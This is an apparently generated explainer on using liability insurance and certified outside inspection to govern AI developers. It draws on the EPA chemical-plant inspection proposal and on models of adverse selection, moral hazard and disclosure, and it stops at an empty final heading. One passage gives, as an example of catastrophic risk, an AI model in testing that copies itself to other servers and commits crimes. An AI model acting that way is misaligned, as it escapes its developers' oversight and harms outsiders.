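# Insurance and certified third-party inspection as tools for AI risk governance

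## What insurance and outside inspection are meant to do

Insurance and outside inspection are two old ways of controlling danger in private industry. An insurer agrees to pay for a company's accidents, so it has a reason to examine how the company works. An outside inspector examines the company for a fee or because the law requires it, and reports to someone other than the company. Boilers, chemical plants and company accounts have all been subject to outside checks, and researchers and lawmakers are now debating whether to use the same tools for companies that train advanced AI models.

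Customers, insurers and regulators cannot tell from a safety policy alone whether an AI developer follows it. Two developers might publish nearly the same policy, promising to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to hold back any model that tests badly. One might keep these promises while the other runs the tests late, on a small budget, and releases anyway. The riskier developer has no reason to reveal this difference. The safer one would like to, but the riskier one could make all the same claims about itself.

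### The terms

Suppose two AI developers could each cause one kind of accident, which would cost outsiders $500 million. The chance of an accident in a given year is 1 in 1,000 at the safer developer and 1 in 100 at the riskier one, so their expected annual losses are $500,000 and $5 million. If the premium (the price of an insurance policy) is risk-based, it rises with the buyer's expected losses. An insurer that knew the odds would charge each developer roughly its expected annual loss, plus something for running costs and profit.

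An insurer that cannot tell how likely each developer is to have a loss has to quote both the same price. If both buy, it breaks even at the average expected loss, $2.75 million. That price is a bargain for the riskier developer, whose expected loss is $5 million, but it is five and a half times the safer developer's expected loss. The safer developer may well buy little cover or none, which leaves the insurer covering a $5 million expected loss for $2.75 million. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of riskier buyers to take more cover when the insurer cannot tell buyers apart.

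Moral hazard arises after a policy is sold, because a buyer whose losses are covered has less reason to prevent them. A developer with full cover against theft of its model, for example, might let its security team shrink. Judge Frank Easterbrook, in a 2003 ruling that the Cato Institute reprinted in part, wrote that "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional risks". One common defence is a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the buyer pays itself. A developer with a $50 million deductible would still have up to $50 million to lose from a theft.

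*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists insurers' other defences: risk-based premiums, monitoring, conditions on cover, and refusal to pay when the buyer broke the terms. Trout asks whether these efforts more than make up for the carelessness that the cover itself created. This is a fair test, although Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has some stake in the answer. Everyone agrees that the efforts sometimes pass it, but not on how often or under what conditions. They do not address deliberate harm, since a company cannot buy insurance for an attack it means to carry out.

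A judgment-proof company is one that could not pay for all the harm it may cause. Say the riskier developer owns only $200 million. After the accident it pays that amount and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $300 million. Its own expected loss is therefore $2 million a year instead of $5 million, so precautions that are well worth their cost to everyone else look too expensive to the company. Trout explains that insurance could fix this, because a risk-based premium turns a distant loss that the company would never fully pay into an annual bill. But a developer wouldn't choose to pay $5 million a year to be rid of a risk that costs it $2 million, so this argument usually ends in a legal duty to insure.

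The terms for outside checking also differ in meaning. An inspection is any examination by an outsider, such as an insurer's engineer spending two days asking how a developer guards its weights. An audit is an inspection against a stated standard that ends in a report. It might check whether the developer ran every test it promised in its published policy, and ran them on the model it released. Certification is a statement by an approved outside body that the developer met the standard, so a hospital buying an AI system doesn't need to read the report. Licensing of auditors means that a government decides who may audit AI developers and can withdraw the permission, because a developer free to hire anyone could hire whoever is easiest to please. In some recent AI proposals, a private body with such a licence is called an independent verification organization, or IVO.

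### The chemical-plant proposal

The idea of combining these pieces into one scheme came from chemical safety in the United States. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the federal government took a larger role in preventing chemical accidents, and section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 led to two sets of rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the first in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the second, the Risk Management Program, in 1996 to address risks outside the plant as well. Plants that held large amounts of dangerous substances had to assess their hazards, estimate how an accident would affect the surrounding area, and send the EPA a summary plan by June 1999.

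About 15,000 sites came under the EPA's rules. The agency had 20 inspectors, who reached about 1.5% of the sites a year, according to de Marcellis-Warin, Peignier and Sinclair-Desgagné (2003) in *L'Inspection des installations dangereuses; les expériences aux États-Unis et en France*. At that rate, a plant could expect a visit roughly every 67 years. Visits were also slow because the rules required plants to have a sound system for managing hazards without saying what it should look like. Inspectors therefore had to judge whether a hazard analysis was any good, which takes far longer than reading a gauge.

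In The New Republic's *A Radical, Realistic Response to the Texas Plant Explosion*, Howard Kunreuther of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School described plant managers as reasoning that inspection is unlikely, compliance is costly, and the penalty may be a few thousand dollars. The EPA fined the West Fertilizer Company, which ran the Texas plant, $2,300 in 2006 for failing to update its plan and did not go back. The site exploded in 2013, killing 15 people. The law allowed much larger fines, and Kunreuther (2015), in *What Make a Regulator Excellent When Faced with Extreme Events?*, gives the maximum as $27,500 a day. Judgment-proofness gave small firms a further reason to skip precautions because, as the paper notes, a major accident would bankrupt them in any case.

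The EPA turned to Wharton for help in the mid-1990s. In a dissertation, *A third party approach to environmental regulation*, Er (1996) added moral hazard to standard economic models of adverse selection and worked out how inspections would affect both. Er, Kunreuther and Rosenthal (1998), in *Utilizing Third‐Party Inspections for Preventing Major Chemical Accidents*, then proposed that certified outsiders help carry out the EPA's rule. They argued that insurers could cover chemical accidents more cheaply, plants could signal that they were safe, and the government would spend less on enforcement. In *Third‐Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation*, Kunreuther, McNulty and Kang (2002) describe a version in which inspection is a voluntary contract between the plant and the inspector, who may only point out violations or may also help the plant comply.

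*The Insurance Industry as a Qualified Third-Party Auditor* (Collins, Belke and colleagues, 2002) gives the most practical account. Its six authors included people from Zurich, AIG, the EPA and Wharton, so the insurance industry, which would gain a new service, helped with the design.

### How the scheme would run

The process starts when a plant applies for environmental liability insurance. The insurer sends one of its own inspectors, much as it already did for other kinds of cover, but the inspector now measures the plant against standards that the regulator supplies, including the risk management rules under section 112(r). This makes the visit an audit in the sense given above. The report goes to the insurer's underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price.

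If the underwriter is satisfied, the insurer issues the policy and sends the plant a copy of the report. A plant that falls short can work with the inspector on its worst problems and try again. Insurers already had some power to make customers act on safety recommendations. In their ordinary business, according to Collins and colleagues, a customer gets 30 days to do so, and usually 30 more, after which the underwriter may give notice of cancellation.

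Then the plant's managers decide whether to send the report to the regulator. If they do, the regulator accepts it as prima facie evidence of compliance (evidence that stands unless rebutted) and holds off on its own inspections. If they don't, the plant is as likely to be inspected by the government as one that never asked for an audit.

Collins and colleagues would let a plant withhold a bad audit report from the government unless it reveals conditions that put lives in immediate danger. They argue that customers would stop letting insurers in if they thought the findings went to the government. This is reasonable, but it means the regulator cannot tell a plant that failed its audit from one that was never audited.

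The last step is re-inspection. Each year, government inspectors visit a statistical sample of the sites that submitted reports and compare their findings with the auditor's. A plant with problems gets a reasonable time to fix them before any fine, though an imminent hazard requires immediate action. An auditor whose work is poor gets advice on how to improve, and if the work remains unacceptable, the regulator stops accepting that auditor's reports. The scheme therefore includes a rough form of licensing, and an accepted report serves as a certificate, although no formal one is issued.

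James Belke, an EPA engineer and one of the six authors, had described a slightly different arrangement in 2001, which de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues summarize. Under it, the EPA certifies auditors and publishes their names, and the plant picks one and pays the fee. The plant still chooses whether to submit the report, and can earn a partial exemption from inspections or lower penalties by doing so. Because the plant hires the auditor, the auditor depends on it for the next job, whereas an insurer's auditor answers to the company that will pay for an accident. Kunreuther, Geoffrey Heal and Peter Orszag argued in a 2002 Brookings policy brief that insurers have good reason to make inspections rigorous, since they bear the cost when something goes wrong. Kleindorfer and Kunreuther (2003) attached the brief to their *Comments on Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* of federal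 regulation.

The proposal was attractive mostly because American insurers had some 7,500 field inspectors, against the EPA's 20. Collins and colleagues thought the programme would cost hardly more than insurers already spent, because the inspectors were making visits anyway. That looks optimistic. The inspectors already had customers to visit and, by the proposal's own account, varied widely in skill. Belke's 2001 version also lists cost as a main drawback, since a full audit under the EPA's rules is long and expensive. An underwriter's survey costs less than a regulatory audit, and the saving depends on how far the survey can replace the audit.

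The EPA dropped the plan after encouraging pilot audits in Delaware and Pennsylvania. Kunreuther told The New Republic that the plan lost support after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the agency turned its attention to air quality and terrorist targets. An EPA spokesperson cited many reasons, including the cost and difficulty of building a new regulatory system. The evidence for the idea therefore comes from theory, those small trials and programmes that share some of its elements.

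### Three claims to test

Kunreuther restated the case in 2015, and it comes down to three claims that can fail separately.

A low-risk firm accepts inspection because a good result lowers its insurance premium, while a high-risk firm declines because it expects no such discount. Economists call this outcome separation, and they call it pooling when an insurer treats all firms alike. The New Republic reports Kunreuther's finding that environmental auditing leads insurers to cut premiums by about half, though this figure appears to come from his modelling and not from insurers' actual prices. Separation works in practice only if an inspector can detect the difference in risk during a visit and the discount is worth more to the firm than the trouble of earning it.

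A firm's refusal to be inspected should therefore be some evidence of danger. According to Kunreuther, firms that turn down inspection are more likely to be high-risk, and Belke likewise expected that many of the most dangerous plants would not volunteer. But a safe firm can also refuse because the audit costs too much or because it fears exposing its trade secrets. The more safe firms refuse, the weaker that evidence becomes.

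The remaining claim is that government auditors can leave certified firms mostly alone and focus on riskier ones. The EPA audited about 225 of 15,000 sites a year, a rate of 1.5%. Suppose that 10,000 sites had sent in good reports and the agency had kept 25 audits for re-inspecting them. The other 200 audits would have gone to the remaining 5,000 sites, raising their rate to 4%, a real gain but still only about one visit every 25 years. Collins and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle", in which each firm that joins raises the odds of a government visit for those still outside, which pushes more of them to join. This works only if the private audits are sound, because a lax auditor would steer the government away from the sites it ought to inspect.

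Er thought the approach suited industries with many small facilities and a narrow, mature technology for which experts could write exact standards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few and large, and their technology changes within months. Insurers also have little record for setting prices, because the accidents that matter most have barely begun to happen. By Trout's reasoning about catastrophes, a big enough accident could make even a rich developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes.

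## Theory: when premiums separate safer developers from riskier ones

The chemical-plant plan relied on insurers to charge safe plants less. Economists can use a small model to work out whether such a discount would lead safer AI developers, but not riskier ones, to seek inspection.

Suppose, as before, that a developer can cause one kind of accident, which would cost outsiders L = $500 million. The yearly chance of an accident is now 1% at a safer developer and 4% at a riskier one, and there are equal numbers of each. Insurers don't know which type a developer is, though the developer itself does. Ignoring running costs and profit, a fair premium is the probability times the loss, or $5 million for a safer developer and $20 million for a riskier one. An insurer that charged both types the same premium would break even at $12.5 million, the pooled premium.

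### Why safer developers leave the pool

At a premium of $12.5 million a year, a safer developer pays $7.5 million more than its expected annual loss. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about average outcomes, would never pay that. A company that an accident could severely damage will pay something above its expected loss, but perhaps not that much. Suppose a developer has $1 billion and its utility (how much it values its wealth) is the logarithm of that wealth, a standard assumption under which each halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount. It would pay up to about $6.9 million for full cover if it is safer and about $27 million if it is riskier, so only the riskier developer buys the pooled policy.

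Each safer developer that leaves raises the break-even premium for those who stay. If half of the safer developers leave, riskier ones make up two-thirds of the pool and the premium rises to $15 million. It reaches $20 million once all the safer ones have left. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, credits George Akerlof with showing how the same thing happens in markets for loans and used cars, where bad borrowers or sellers of bad cars can crowd out everyone else.

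Some insurance markets instead attract the lower-risk customers. Trout cites research in which anxious, careful people buy more cover and overconfident people buy less. Nobody has established whether this happens with companies. It might well happen with AI developers, since a founder who thinks an accident is impossible is likely to take more risks and see no point in insurance. The pool wouldn't collapse in that case, but the developers who most need an insurer's attention would be outside it.

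### A menu of deductibles

Even when safer developers fear a loss enough to buy a pooled policy, a competitor can always attract them by selling slightly less cover at a lower price, as Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. Suppose a rival offers the pooled policy with a $50 million deductible for $11.5 million, a saving of $1 million. The deductible costs a safer developer $500,000 a year on average, so it switches unless it is very afraid of a $50 million loss, in which case the rival can try a smaller deductible. A riskier developer stays with the original insurer because the deductible would cost it $2 million a year on average. The rival now collects $11.5 million for cover that costs it $4.5 million, while the original insurer, left with the riskier developer, collects $12.5 million for cover that costs $20 million.

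If the market settles down at all, then, each type must buy a different contract. The riskier developer gets full cover at its own fair price of $20 million. The safer one gets a cheap rate, 1% of the amount covered, but the insurer limits that amount so that riskier developers won't want the same deal. Write W for what a developer owns, q for the amount of cover in the safer contract, pS and pR for the two accident probabilities, and U for utility. Riskier developers keep away from the safer contract as long as

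U(W − pR·L) ≥ (1 − pR)·U(W − pS·q) + pR·U(W − pS·q − L + q)

The left side is a riskier developer's utility with full cover at its own rate. The right side is its utility if it poses as a safer developer, pays the lower rate, and bears the uncovered part of any loss. For the developer with $1 billion and logarithmic utility, the largest q that satisfies the condition is about $123 million. The safer developer's contract therefore costs about $1.2 million and has a deductible of about $377 million.

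This outcome is called separation because each developer's choice of cover reveals its type. To separate itself, the safer developer has to go mostly uninsured. That leaves it about as well off as if it had bought full cover for $6 million. Its fair price is $5 million, so the insurers' inability to identify safer developers costs it roughly $1 million a year. Riskier developers don't gain from this loss. As Rothschild and Stiglitz point out, they are no better off than if the safer ones didn't exist.

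The scheme also depends on each buyer holding only one policy, or on insurers knowing about every policy a buyer holds. Otherwise a riskier developer could buy the small, cheap policy from four insurers and have almost full cover for about $5 million. Insurers commonly guard against this with terms that deny payment for a loss another policy covers.

Sometimes no set of contracts is stable. Suppose that only 5% of developers were riskier. The pooled price for full cover would then be $5.75 million. Safer developers would prefer this to a contract with a $377 million deductible, and riskier developers would like it too. A rival insurer could therefore draw customers away from the separate contracts by offering a pooled policy, but another could then break up the pool in the way just described. With these numbers, no stable set exists when riskier developers make up less than about 8% of the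 market. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that small differences in risk have the same effect, because safer buyers then lose little by pooling.

In 2018, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko modeled a market where both insurers and customers choose what to disclose about customers' policies. In their model, a stable outcome always exists. When there are two types of buyer, safer and riskier, everyone buys the same pooled policy, and riskier buyers top it up to full cover at their own higher price. Safer buyers still subsidize riskier ones through the pooled policy, so competition among insurers won't necessarily give a safer developer a price based on its own risk.

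Deductibles also sort buyers only if those buyers are risk-averse, and for AI this is probably the worse of their weaknesses. A risk-neutral riskier developer would buy any amount of cover at the 1% rate, because each dollar of cover costs it one cent and is worth four cents in expected payouts, so the insurer couldn't safely sell any cover at that rate. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets has little reason to be risk-averse about a $500 million loss, so insurers will need someone to inspect large developers to tell them apart.

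### Paying for an inspection

Suppose an inspector charges $1 million and never makes a mistake. A safer developer that would otherwise pay the pooled premium of $12.5 million now pays $5 million plus the fee, which saves it $6.5 million. A riskier developer would spend $1 million to prove that it deserves a $20 million premium, so it doesn't apply for inspection. Once the safer developers have left the pool, insurers charge everyone who remains $20 million.

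The $6.5 million figure is the most favourable estimate of the saving, because it assumes that the developer would otherwise have bought the pooled policy. A risk-neutral safer developer that is free to go uninsured would rather bear its expected loss of $5 million than pay $6 million for an inspection and a policy. The more fearful developer with $1 billion is better off inspected than uninsured, but by only about $900,000 a year, and it does about as well with the large deductible. A premium discount therefore matters most to developers that need cover anyway. Some do need it, because business customers, Trout reports, practically insist on general liability and cyber policies before they will deal with an AI developer.

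Real inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose that 20% of riskier developers pass and 10% of safer ones fail. If 50 developers of each type apply, 55 pass, of whom 10 are riskier, and 45 fail, of whom 40 are riskier. The break-even premium is then about $7.7 million for developers that pass and about $18.3 million for those that fail.

| Average yearly cost, including any inspection fee | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
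|---|---|---|
| One pooled premium, no inspection | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| Inspection without errors; only safer developers apply | $6.0m | $20.0m |
| Inspection with errors; everyone applies | $9.8m | $17.2m |

The errors cut a safer developer's average saving from $6.5 million to $2.7 million. They also make applying financially risky, because a safer developer that fails pays $19.3 million including the fee, far more than the pooled price. A cautious management might decide not to apply.

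Inspection errors can give a riskier developer a reason to apply, since it might pass by mistake. It wouldn't apply if it could still pay the pooled price of $12.5 million without an inspection, because applying costs it $17.2 million on average. But insurers can't keep offering the pooled price if only riskier developers are left to take it. If they charge $20 million to anyone without an inspection, a riskier developer saves an average of $2.8 million by applying. Both types then apply, so insurers can learn about a developer's risk only from its inspection results. A higher inspection fee would help a little, because at these premiums riskier developers would start to drop out once the fee exceeded about $3.8 million.

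### Sorting developers and making them safer

If riskier developers pay their $20 million premiums and carry on as before, the average chance of an accident is still 2.5%. The premiums are fairer and may persuade some riskier developers to do less, but they make an individual developer safer only if it changes its practices to earn a lower premium.

A developer's incentive to reduce its risk is the gap between what the two types pay. Suppose a developer could cut its risk from 4% to 1% by spending $10 million a year on security and testing. The spending would be worthwhile because it would prevent $15 million a year in expected losses. With error-free inspection, the developer's premium falls by $15 million, so it spends the money. With the error-prone inspector, its average premium falls by only about $7.4 million, from $16.2 million to $8.8 million, so it doesn't. With a pooled premium,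 it has no reason to spend the money because its premium stays the same.

But a developer with no insurance would also save $15 million, if it could pay for its accidents and the courts made it do so. For a solvent, clear-headed company, then, perfect risk-based premiums only reproduce the incentive that liability already gives, and imperfect ones weaken it. This weakening is moral hazard, and Trout's general account starts from it. Insurance can reduce harm overall only where something else has already made companies too careless. Trout calls the causes of that carelessness background distortions. They limit how much harm insurers could prevent, and insurers still have to prevent more harm than moral hazard adds.

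Trout finds many such distortions among frontier developers. They are competing for market share, and some could fail if they fall behind, which makes a rare accident seem a distant worry. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors copy much of the benefit. One company's disaster could also damage the others' reputations. Managers may expect the government to help after a disaster, and founders of young technology companies tend to be optimistic.

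These pressures affect some risks more than others. If a chatbot makes things up, customers complain and buy from someone else, so its developer already has a reason to fix it. Trout therefore expects little from insurance against small, frequent failures that harm customers. The case for insurance is stronger for rare and very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because competition does little to prevent them. An example is a model in testing that copies itself to other servers and commits crimes there.

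Whether insurers then make enough effort depends, in Trout's account, on several features of the market:

- **The buyer.** Large companies can supply the information that insurers need, and it is worth an insurer's while to study them one by one.
- **The risk.** Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers struggle when harm takes decades to appear or when criminals cause it on purpose.
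- **The insurer.** Specialists do better than generalists, and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) do best, since the owners gain directly from fewer accidents.
- **The competition.** An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the newly safer customer to a cheaper rival. One that covers the whole industry keeps the benefit.

The framework is useful for ruling things out, but Trout relies mostly on theory and doesn't try to quantify either side of the balance. One American study that Trout cites found both sorting and improvement. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring by their car insurer in return for a possible discount, and they then became 30% safer still. That is encouraging, though car insurers have many crashes to learn from and a cheap device to record how people drive.

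Scholars disagree about whether insurers can judge how careful an AI developer is, but insurers who can't may still be able to measure its size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums would restrain the industry, because they rise with activity. If a premium depends on the number of users, a developer that doubles its users pays more, which gives it some reason to expand more slowly. But it pays the same whether or not it tests its models properly, so such premiums may slow safer developers as much as riskier ones.

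### When the loss is larger than the company

The sums above assume that the developer could pay $500 million. If a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion in harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year, which is also the fair premium for full cover. But this developer is judgment-proof and can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year, a tenth of that premium.

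Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved that a risk-neutral company in this position buys no cover at all, even at a fair price. One that dislikes risk may buy, but only if it is rich enough. With p for the probability, L for the harm and y for the company's assets, it stays uninsured whenever

(1 − p)·U(y) > U(y − p·L)

The left side is the developer's expected utility without insurance, counting bankruptcy as zero. The right side is its utility after paying for full cover. If utility is the square root of wealth, which implies a moderate dislike of risk, the developer will buy full cover only if it has at least about $100 billion in assets, five times what it has.

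The developer also underinvests in precautions for the same reason. Halving the chance of the accident would prevent $100 million a year in expected harm but save the developer only $10 million. If the precautions cost $15 million, the developer won't take them. Discounts for inspected companies can't solve this while cover is voluntary, because even a perfectly accurate premium is ten times the developer's own expected loss.

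Shavell shows that a legal duty to insure could either strengthen or weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If insurers can observe care, halving the risk cuts the developer's premium by $100 million, so it spends the $15 million needed. If they can't, the premium is the same whatever the developer does, and with full cover it has no financial reason to take any care, whereas without insurance it had $20 billion to lose. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $200 million in assets must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training than it would without insurance.

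Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that when care is hard to observe, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better than requiring them to buy liability insurance. However, an asset requirement shuts out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case.

Nobody could buy $200 billion of cover. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than $20 billion. If the developer added a $20 billion policy to its $20 billion in assets, $40 billion would be available to pay for an accident, and the company would face $40 million of the $200 million expected harm, twice as much as before but still only a fifth of the total.

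Trout doesn't think the judgment-proof problem is the main one with frontier developers. Based on their finances in mid-2025, the largest technology companies could clearly have paid a $20 billion claim, though several start-ups probably couldn't. Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the limit of commercial insurance. Far more of the industry would be unable to pay for a $200 billion accident. In that case, the competitive pressures that Trout emphasizes would add to the problem Shavell described.

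### When premiums part from expected harm

An insurer pays what a court orders its customer to pay, which may be much less than the harm. Suppose a safer developer is expected to cause $5 million in harm and courts would hold it liable for 80% of that, while a riskier one is expected to cause $20 million but operates where courts would hold it liable for only 20%. Both have a fair premium of $4 million, although the second is four times as dangerous. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list uncertainty about liability law among the obstacles to pricing AI risk. An insurer may also find it cheaper to prevent a lawsuit than an accident. Paying for lawyers who keep an investigator's findings from becoming evidence might reduce its payouts as much as paying for better testing.

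The form of liability also matters, and the two main theoretical arguments differ on which form works better. Under strict liability a developer pays for any accident it causes, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence can work better for a judgment-proof company. In the $200 billion example, a developer can avoid its entire $20 million expected liability by spending $15 million on the required precautions, so it does. Trout prefers strict liability wherever insurers are supposed to improve safety, because under a negligence rule an insurer can limit its payouts by arguing about fault or by keeping the industry's usual standard of care low. Shavell's argument is strongest for uninsured developers and Trout's for insured ones. Shavell's also requires courts to know what proper care is, which is difficult with AI.

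Correlated losses are a separate problem because an insurer can't spread them over many customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz excluded such risks from their model, and gave nuclear war, flood and plague as examples. Some AI risks may belong in this group. Tomei and colleagues warn that when many businesses build on the same AI model, one fault could spread through whole industries.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $500 million loss. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect one a year and will almost never see more than four. If the customers all rely on the same model and fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $50 billion in the other. The average loss is still $500 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $50 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer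 must pay them $2.5 billion a year, which raises each customer's premium from $5 million to $30 million. A safer developer may then decline cover because of the price, even if the insurer has judged its risk accurately.

Large developers can also insure themselves. Many big companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, and Trout says that Google and Microsoft already use them. A captive keeps the risk inside the company, so it doesn't create moral hazard the way an outside insurer does. But the captive's managers work for the company they are supposed to judge, so outsiders can learn very little from its premiums. If the largest developers insure themselves, independent insurers lose the customers whose risks are most worth studying closely, and smaller developers face a thinner market.

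Competition can also push premiums below expected losses. Trout describes how insurers entering a new market may charge too little on purpose, to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. They may also undercharge by accident. Suppose that three insurers study a riskier developer and estimate its yearly chance of an accident at 2%, 4% and 6%. The correct figure is 4%, which makes the expected loss $20 million a year, but the developer buys from the insurer that estimated 2% and charges $10 million. That insurer loses an average of $10 million a year on the policy. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced insurers allow for it by charging more when they are unsure, though an underwriter who expects to leave before the claims arrive has less reason to. While cover is this cheap, safer developers have little reason to get inspected. If anyone can buy a policy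 for $4 million, a safer developer whose fair premium is $5 million has no reason to spend $1 million proving that it is safer.

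## Theory: what a refusal to be inspected reveals

If a developer turns down an inspection when a good result would have earned it an insurance discount, the refusal suggests to the insurer that the developer didn't expect a good result. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) develop this reasoning. Applied to inspection, it implies that when inspection is free and everyone thinks it through, every developer except the riskiest gains by accepting, so a refusal identifies the riskiest. Economists call this unravelling, because the safest developers accept first, which makes refusal look worse for everyone else.

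### Five developers and a free inspection

Suppose five developers have fair premiums of $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $10 million. Each developer knows its own figure. Insurers know the five figures but not which developer has which, so they start by charging everyone the average, $6 million. Inspections cost nothing and are always right.

1. The $2 million and $4 million developers accept inspection, since each then pays less than $6 million.
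2. The other three have an average fair premium of $8 million, so insurers charge that to anyone without an inspection. The $6 million developer now accepts too.
3. The price of silence rises to $9 million, and the $8 million developer accepts.
4. Only the $10 million developer remains. It pays $10 million whether it accepts or not.

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may leave the number off the label, but can't lie about it. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller who had put even three apples in it would have said so. By the same reasoning, the buyer should take a label of "at least six" to mean exactly six.

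The argument holds even when a single seller offers a new product to first-time customers, because the customers reason from the seller's motives and need no track record. This makes it more relevant to frontier AI, where developers are few and accident records are short.

But the argument has demanding conditions. Insurers must know that the developer could have had an inspection and that the developer knows its own risk. Milgrom adds that the audience must be able to detect when someone is withholding information and must treat silence with "extreme skepticism", an attitude that later researchers have tested in laboratories. Grossman warned that the result fails once disclosure is costly, and urged extreme caution about its policy implications.

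### When inspection is costly

If an inspection costs $1.5 million, a developer accepts only when its own premium plus $1.5 million is less than the premium charged to developers that refuse. The three safest developers still accept, one after another, and the premium for refusing rises to $9 million. The developer whose own premium would be $8 million would pay a total of $9.5 million if it accepted, so it refuses, as does the riskiest developer.

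If inspection costs $3 million, the safest developer accepts it because it then pays $5 million in total instead of $6 million. The premium for developers that refuse rises to $7 million, which is exactly what the developer with a $4 million fair premium would pay in total if it accepted. If that developer refuses, the process stops there. Insurers then learn very little from a refusal, because the four developers that refuse have an average fair premium of $7 million, compared with $6 million for all five.

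The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a general version of this argument in 1983, which Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. There is a cut-off, and only firms on the good side of it disclose. Write c for the cost of an inspection and T for the fair premium at which a developer is indifferent between accepting and declining. Then

T + c = the average fair premium of developers at or above T

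If fair premiums are spread evenly between $2 million and $10 million, the cut-off is T = 10 − 2c, in millions of dollars. When an inspection costs $1.5 million, developers with fair premiums below $7 million accept it. At $3 million, only those below $4 million accept, and at $4 million nobody does. Each extra $1 million of cost lowers the cut-off by $2 million, because the developers that drop out make the silent group look safer, which leads others to join it.

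Some markets have more than one stable outcome. If insurers in the earlier example of five developers and a $1.5 million inspection already charge $10 million to any developer that declines inspection, the $8 million developer accepts, because it then pays only $9.5 million in total. The price of declining therefore stays at $10 million. Smith shows that firms prefer whichever outcome involves less disclosure. Here, the three safest developers pay the same in both outcomes, while the two riskiest pay more when declining costs $10 million. An industry association would therefore have some reason to persuade insurers that declining is normal.

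Inspections don't reduce the total premium bill in this model either. The five developers pay $30 million between them regardless of what insurers know, and three inspections add $4.5 million. The $6 million developer pays $7.5 million, more than it paid before anyone offered inspections. Any benefit to society has to come from elsewhere, such as safer practices or a regulator using its time better.

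### When there may be nothing to disclose

Companies sometimes withhold information even when disclosing it would cost them almost nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price but leave its future earnings unchanged. One answer, in Smith's account, is that investors can't tell whether the managers have a forecast at all, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers without a forecast.

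Suppose each of the five developers has a 50% chance of holding a reliable measurement of its own risk. A developer without one can't prove that it has none, and its fair premium is $6 million on average. If the $8 million and $10 million developers keep quiet whenever they have a measurement, an insurer breaks even by charging every developer that reports no measurement about $6.9 million. The riskiest developer saves about $3.1 million by hiding its result. If the chance of lacking a measurement were only 10%, that premium would be about $8.6 million and only the riskiest developer would hide its result.

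Dye's argument weakens the inference from missing test results more than the inference from a refused inspection. When inspection is free and open to all, a developer that doesn't know its own risk can expect to pay an average premium of $6 million after an inspection, compared with $6.9 million if it discloses nothing. Having no results is then a poor excuse for refusing, although a cautious management might still refuse for fear of a $10 million premium. The reasoning also requires that an inspector can measure the risk. If nobody can estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, the developer has no private knowledge of that risk, so its refusal can't reveal any.

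### Disclosure and signalling

Disclosure can distinguish safer developers from riskier ones even if an inspection costs them all the same, because their results differ. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied markets where people cannot verify quality directly and must infer it from what others do. An action can then distinguish the better type only if it is easier for that type.

In Spence's example, half the workers might produce 1 unit of value and the other half 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the required amount if it is more than 1, and more productive workers will get it if it is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if education teaches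 nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A certificate from an inspector who passes everyone doesn't distinguish safer developers from riskier ones, just as education in Spence's model wouldn't distinguish more productive workers from less productive ones if it were equally hard for both to get. If the certificate costs every developer $1 million, a riskier one will buy it whenever a safer one would. Er and colleagues wrote that third-party inspection may signal a chemical plant's safety, but in Spence's strict sense it does so only if preparing for the inspection is harder for a dangerous plant. A similar difference is plausible for some AI developers, since one that never kept test records would need months to assemble them.

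Signalling can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, everyone would earn 1.5 if nobody could signal. When education separates the workers, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. An expensive safety procedure could likewise distinguish safer AI developers from riskier ones while leaving all of them worse off and making nobody safer.

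Grossman considered warranties as a substitute for proof. A car maker may struggle to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers should then be suspicious of a maker that offers less than full cover. Warranties are much less useful for catastrophic AI risk, because a judgment-proof developer couldn't keep the promise.

### Turning a refusal into a probability

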